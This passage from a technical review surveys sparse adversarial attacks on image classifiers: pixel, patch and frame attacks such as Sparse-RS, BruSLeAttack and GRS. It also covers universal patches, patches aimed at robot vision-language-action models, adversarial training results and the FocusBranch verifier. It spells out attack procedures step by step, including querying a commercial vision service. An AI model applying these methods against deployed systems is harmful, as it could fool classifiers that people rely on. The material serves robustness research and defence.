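The next table compares these attacks with gradient methods that are allowed the same changes to the image. For patches, the gradient method is LOAP, by Rao, Stutz and Schiele, which alternates gradient steps on the colours with small trial moves of the patch. For frames, it is PGD applied to the border pixels. Each cell gives the success rate on VGG, then on ResNet. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries when untargeted and 50,000 when targeted.

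| Task | Random search | Estimated gradients | White-box gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 20 by 20 patch | 87.8%, 79.5% | 55.1%, 40.6% | 98.3%, 82.2% |
| Targeted, 40 by 40 patch | 72.7%, 55.6% | 23.9%, 18.4% | 99.4%, 94.8% |
| Untargeted, 2-pixel frame | 90.2%, 94.0% | 57.6%, 70.6% | 100%, 100% |
| Targeted, 3-pixel frame | 65.7%, 88.0% | 16.1%, 40.6% | 100%, 100% |

Random search beat the white-box attack PGD0 on scattered pixels but lost to white-box gradient attacks on every patch and frame task. This is probably because gradients work well for choosing colours, which form a continuous, convex set once the pixels are fixed, but poorly for choosing which pixels to change. PGD succeeded every time on frames, where only the colours can vary. The gap on ResNet was under three points for untargeted patches and 39 points for targeted ones.

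An attacker without the weights can't use this advantage. Gradients estimated from queries did much worse than random search on all four tasks.

### One patch for every image

Croce and colleagues also made universal patches. Like the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, these have to make the classifier predict a chosen class on unseen images and at any position. Attackers without access to the target's weights had usually made such patches on their own network and hoped they would transfer to the target.

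Croce and colleagues instead ran random search directly on the target model. They pasted the patch at random positions on 30 training images and kept a change if it lowered the total loss across them. Every 10,000 iterations they drew new images and positions so that the patch would not become specialised to one set. They then tested the patch on 500 other images, at 100 random positions each, and repeated the experiment for ten target classes.

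A 50 by 50 patch, which covers 5% of the image, produced the target class 71% of the time on VGG and 30% on ResNet. Patches made with gradients on one network worked more than 92% of the time on new images for that network, but at most 3.3% of the time on the other. Results also varied widely by class. On ResNet, patches for "digital clock" worked 92.5% of the time, while patches for the colobus monkey never worked, although they worked 80.1% of the time on VGG. Universal frames six pixels wide worked 55.5% of the time on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet, and none of the frames transferred between the networks.

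Croce and colleagues give the budget as 100,000 queries, but each iteration evaluates 30 images, so creating a single patch takes 3 million evaluations. The operator of a paid service could charge for all of them or notice the traffic. But the attacker only has to create the patch once and can then use it on any number of images.

### Black-box sparse attacks since 2022

Sparse-RS keeps no record of the modifications it has rejected, whereas the search Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) introduced in *BRUSLEATTACK* does. It draws a random colour for each pixel, so that it only has to decide which pixels to replace. It tracks how often removing each pixel's new colour raised the loss, relative to how often that colour was in use, and becomes more likely to keep the new colours that seem to matter. When it needs new pixels to replace, it favours those whose random colour differs most from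 the original.

BruSLeAttack improves on Sparse-RS slightly for easy attacks and substantially for hard ones. On an ordinary ResNet-50, with 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.6% of images and Sparse-RS on 95.4%. In targeted attacks with about 500 pixels, the rates were 88.6% and 69.3% after 4,000 queries, but 97.7% and 94.3% after 10,000, so the main benefit is speed. Vo and colleagues also gave Sparse-RS the fixed random colours. This did not help it, so the simpler choice of colours cannot explain the improvement by itself. They also tried both attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, with 5,000 queries per image. In this small demonstration, BruSLeAttack succeeded on every image, while Sparse-RS failed on four.

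These are the developers' own comparisons, but others have accepted the ranking. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) treats BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks. It proposes a defence that multiplies all of a classifier's raw scores by a random factor at each query. The winning class stays the same, but the attacker can no longer tell whether the loss fell because of the new pixels or because of the factor. Sparse-RS also compares scores between queries, so the defence should hinder it too. An attacker can average over repeated queries, but this increases the number of queries the attack needs.

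For patches, Patch-RS is still a standard baseline but no longer the strongest attack. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image with thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches. In the paper's tests on a ResNet-50, with about 2% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 95.8% for IMPACT, a 2025 method that evolves several irregular patches, and 92.4% for Patch-RS. However, STROKE and IMPACT can spread their changes over the image, while Patch-RS has to keep them in one block. STROKE also controls the average coverage over a batch of images, so an individual image can exceed 2%.

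Researchers also study patches on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues compute a fixed patch from the first few moments of a task and leave it in view for the rest. The patch significantly reduced the robots' success in simulation and in real environments. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single patch to work across tasks and viewpoints by randomly moving, skewing and rotating it during the search. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps a universal patch around a ball in the robot's workspace and, like Sparse-RS, uses only the model's outputs to design it. Such patches have to work from different angles and distances, which neither Patch-RS nor Frame-RS takes into account.

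## Do robust classifiers withstand sparse changes?

Both of Croce's papers test whether adversarial training against one kind of change also protects a classifier against sparse changes.

### Training on one kind of change, testing on another

Croce and Hein compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers and five MNIST classifiers. In each group, one classifier had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training against Linf changes, L2 changes, changes of up to 20 pixels made with PGD0, or hidden changes made with sigma-PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 test images, and the second column gives accuracy without an attack.

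| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, CornerSearch, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, sigma-PGD, 100 pixels | MNIST, CornerSearch, 15 pixels | MNIST, PGD0, 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Linf | 79.9% | 10.8% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| L2 | 80.4% | 13.8% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 34.0% |
| L0 (PGD0) | 82.3% | 46.0% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 74.6% |
| Hidden (sigma-PGD) | 76.2% | 5.6% | 62.8% | 15.4% | 9.4% |

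On CIFAR-10, training on Linf or L2 changes helped only a little against CornerSearch. The L0-trained classifier kept 46.0% accuracy, more than three times as much as any other. On MNIST, L2 training helped a lot, but the Linf-trained classifier fell to 0.0%, below the ordinary classifier's 9.2%.

Protection didn't carry over between the two kinds of sparse change either. Under sigma-PGD, the L0-trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 34.6%, while the L2-trained one kept 53.2%. The classifier trained on hidden changes kept only 5.6% under CornerSearch. This is probably because a hidden change alters up to 100 pixels by modest amounts, so it is closer to an L2 or Linf change than to ten pixels turned black or white.

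The results for the Linf-trained MNIST classifier also depended heavily on the attack. SparseFool left 96.0% robust accuracy and PGD0 left 60.0%, but the black-box Pointwise Attack left 1.6% and CornerSearch 0.0%. The two weaker attacks both use gradients, which suggests gradient masking, where a classifier's gradients give an attacker little useful information even though successful changes exist. Testing only with SparseFool would have made the classifier look almost immune to sparse changes.

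### Sparse-RS lowers earlier estimates

Croce and colleagues used Sparse-RS to test four more classifiers that were supposed to be robust. Two were CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially trained against L2 and L1 changes. The other two were Lukas Schott and colleagues' MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, which classify a digit by searching for the best way to generate it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images. Each prediction takes 50 gradient steps, repeated 1,000 times. Computing gradients through the whole process takes too much computation, so Schott and colleagues had tested only black-box attacks. The table shows the robust accuracy under each attack, converted from the paper's robust error.

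| Attack | L2-trained, 24 pixels | L1-trained, 24 pixels | ABS, 12 pixels | Binary ABS, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack | not tested | not tested | 69% | 77% |
| PGD0 | 31.3% | 27.3% | not tested | not tested |
| CornerSearch | 40.7% | 35.1% | 71% | 72% |
| Sparse-RS | 14.3% | 19.0% | 45% | 49% |

Sparse-RS lowered every estimate substantially. The ABS figures come from only 100 images, but the small sample can't explain drops of 24 and 28 percentage points. Both attacks had a budget of 50,000 queries in the ABS tests, which Sparse-RS split evenly among five random starts.

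Under the weaker attacks, PGD0 and CornerSearch, the L2-trained CIFAR-10 classifier also looked more robust than the L1-trained one, but under Sparse-RS it was less robust. The advantage of L1 training was much larger when the attacker could change 24 features instead of 24 pixels, with robust accuracy of 61.7% for the L1-trained classifier and 36.6% for the L2-trained one. Changing 24 features gives a perturbation with an L1 length of at most 24, while changing 24 pixels can give up to 72, so the feature attack stays closer to the perturbations used in L1 training.

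All four classifiers had seemed more robust than they were because they had been tested with weak attacks. The 46.0% measured for the L0-trained classifier with CornerSearch in 2019 may also be too high, because that attack may have been too weak.

### Sparse-PGD and the ensemble

Sparse-PGD, the white-box attack by Zhong and Liu, chooses pixels and colours separately. It gives every pixel a continuous score and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. In each iteration it takes a gradient step on the scores and another on the colours. A pixel outside the current set can gain score over many steps until it replaces one inside, which PGD0 does not allow. If the set stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new random scores.

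Zhong and Liu measured how much each part of the attack contributes on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 classifier. PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Separating pixel locations from colours weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random redraws lowered it to 18.1%.

The attack has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the pixels it is currently changing, which helps refine a promising set of pixels. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so a newly selected pixel already has a useful colour. Sparse-AutoAttack is an ensemble that runs both versions and Sparse-RS for up to 10,000 iterations each. It counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail.

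Sparse-PGD is also fast enough for adversarial training, since it already works fairly well with 20 iterations. When Zhong and Liu trained with 20 iterations of Sparse-RS instead, they got almost no robustness. They used Sparse-PGD to train one classifier with standard adversarial training (sAT) and one with TRADES (sTRADES), which also penalises a classifier for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the pixel budget used in training. Against 20-pixel attacks, sTRADES reached 34.0% robust accuracy when trained with 20 pixels, 61.7% with 120 and 55.5% with 200.

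The next table shows how CIFAR-10 classifiers did against the ensemble. Where there are several classifiers of one kind, it gives the range.

| Training | Classifiers | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Linf | 4 | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 | 4 | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 | 2 | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| L0 with PGD0 | 2 | 13.9–15.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sAT | 1 | 57.4% | 36.2% |
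| sTRADES | 1 | 71.6% | 61.7% |

Zhong and Liu trained new classifiers with PGD0 instead of reusing the originals from 2019. They kept the same settings but used a different network, and trained separate classifiers for each pixel budget in the last three rows. CornerSearch alone cut the new classifiers' accuracy to 20.7% and 22.1% at 10 pixels, so part of the gap between 46.0% and 15% comes from the change in classifiers. But the new results reverse the 2019 ranking. Classifiers trained on PGD0's sparse changes were more vulnerable to sparse changes than those trained on Linf, L2 or L1.

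Testing with PGD0 alone would not have revealed this. With a budget of 20 pixels, the two classifiers trained against PGD0 kept 56.0% and 61.1% robust accuracy under that attack but 2.4% and 4.5% under the ensemble, so they had mostly learned to resist PGD0 specifically. The same thing happened on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 200 pixels, a classifier trained with PGD0 kept 1.8% robust accuracy, while one trained with Sparse-PGD kept 61.2%.

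The table also shows that Linf training helps considerably against L0 attacks when the budget is small, which qualifies Croce and Hein's conclusion that it does not help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that with five pixels, the ensemble left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.7% accuracy, an Linf-trained one with 44.3% and an L2-trained one with 59.7%. With 30 pixels, the two robust classifiers kept 0.7% and 0.0%, respectively.

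### Patches expose a gap in the ensemble

Another result from Zhong and Liu suggests that even the 61.7% for sTRADES is too high. They attacked an sTRADES classifier with two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which lowered its accuracy to 46.7%. Two such patches change at most 18 pixels, so a perfect attack with a budget of 20 scattered pixels would lower accuracy at least as much. The classifier is apparently the same in both tests, since its accuracy without an attack was 89.8% each time. If so, the ensemble missed successful changes on at least 15% of the test images.

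The gradient step size may be one reason. For scattered pixels, Sparse-PGD moves each colour value by a quarter of its range per step, a size Zhong and Liu chose by testing an L1-trained classifier. For patches, they used steps one twentieth as large. When they attacked the sTRADES classifier with a 5 by 5 patch, its robust accuracy was 26.7% with the small steps and 58.1% with the large ones. Large steps may also weaken the scattered-pixel attack on this classifier, but they did not report that test.

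The patch results again show that classifiers best withstand the kind of change they were trained on. Under the 5 by 5 patch, a classifier trained on such patches kept 55.9% accuracy, about twice as much as the one trained on scattered pixels.

### Why the attacks fail in different places

The November 2026 paper *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the ensemble on nine public CIFAR-10 classifiers with Linf or L2 training. When the attack could change 20 pixels, their accuracy fell to between 4.7% and 13.7%. The two classifiers trained on sparse attacks kept 35.2% (sAT) and 61.3% (sTRADES).

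On those two, almost all of the ensemble's strength came from Sparse-RS, which left 35.2% and 61.4% on its own, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD left 75% to 84%. The projected version of Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS on an ImageNet XCiT, a vision transformer with Linf training. With 50 pixels, it left 30.5% and Sparse-RS left 40.3%.

The paper explains this by treating every sparse attack as a search that has a way to propose the next change and a rule for accepting it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, so misleading gradients can lead it to worse and worse images. This happened on sAT and sTRADES, which were trained against Sparse-PGD. On both, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices than those it ranked low. Sparse-RS proposes changes without the gradient and keeps only improvements, so misleading gradients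 can't harm it, but it wastes steps when the gradient is informative. After 100 steps of search on the XCiT, a gradient-guided proposal was 4.3 times as likely to lower the loss as one from Sparse-RS. On sAT and sTRADES, it was only 0.6 times as likely.

GRS, the paper's own attack, combines gradient-guided proposals with Sparse-RS's rule of keeping only improvements. Each step works as follows:

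1. For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how much changing it would help. Draw new pixels at random, favouring those with high predictions.
2. For every changed pixel, predict how much it currently contributes. Draw the same number of pixels to restore, strongly favouring those that contribute least.
3. Set each new pixel to the corner of the colour cube that the signs of the gradient point to.
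4. Keep the swap only if it lowers the margin loss. Until a swap succeeds, don't propose the same pixels again.

A temperature T controls the strength of the preference in the first two steps. The attack standardises the predictions and draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. For new pixels, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to restore, T is 1, which raises that ratio to about 7.4. The paper uses the lower temperature there because the gradient predictions were much more accurate for pixels already in use. On the four robust ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between predicted and true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for those pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for new ones.

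The paper compares GRS with the ensemble in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger in eight, including sTRADES (58.0% against 61.3%) and the XCiT (26.4% against 28.4%). It was significantly weaker in one, an L2-trained ResNet-18 (6.4% against 4.7%), and the other nine showed no significant difference. GRS needs less than half the ensemble's maximum computation, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the three member attacks together. But it needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker who sees only scores.

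The explanation is incomplete. On sAT and sTRADES, none of the paper's measurements of single changes showed an advantage from using the gradient, and the paper doesn't explain why GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES.

### Proving that no change works

Failed attacks can't prove that an image is safe, however many are tried, and neither GRS nor the ensemble finds every successful change. On sAT, GRS left 34.8% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 35.2%, but together they left only 31.9%, because each succeeded on some images where the other failed.

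A verifier tries to prove that no change of k pixels alters the classifier's decision on a given image. FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, first computes linear functions that never exceed the margins between the correct class and the others. The worst change to a linear function is easy to find because each pixel contributes separately, so the verifier picks the k most harmful pixels. If the function for every other class stays positive under its worst change, no change of k pixels can alter the decision.

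These bounds are often too loose to give an answer, so FocusBranch splits the problem into smaller cases. For example, one case might require that at least two of the changed pixels lie in the set {1, 3, 7, 8}. FocusBranch can replace it with three cases that use the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, since any two of the four pixels appear together in at least one of them. Each new case allows fewer images, which makes the bounds tighter. FocusBranch can also split a case by fixing the position of one more changed pixel. When it can't split a case any further, it passes the case to an exact but slow solver.

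Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on six fully connected MNIST networks with a budget of five pixels. They started with 600 pairs of network and image and removed those for which they already knew a successful change within the budget, mostly from running an attack called σ-zero. FocusBranch verified 367 of the remaining 421 pairs, or 87.2%, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier verifier. The networks' average robust accuracy at five pixels is therefore between 61% and 70%, whereas an attack alone would have given only the upper bound.

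Five of the six networks were adversarially trained against sparse changes, and all six were small, with 384 to 1,536 neurons. Allowing a sixth pixel made verification much harder, and FocusBranch verified 200 of 360 candidates (56%) under the same limit of 30 minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one small network on ten images with a budget of three pixels, and FocusBranch verified four of the five candidates.
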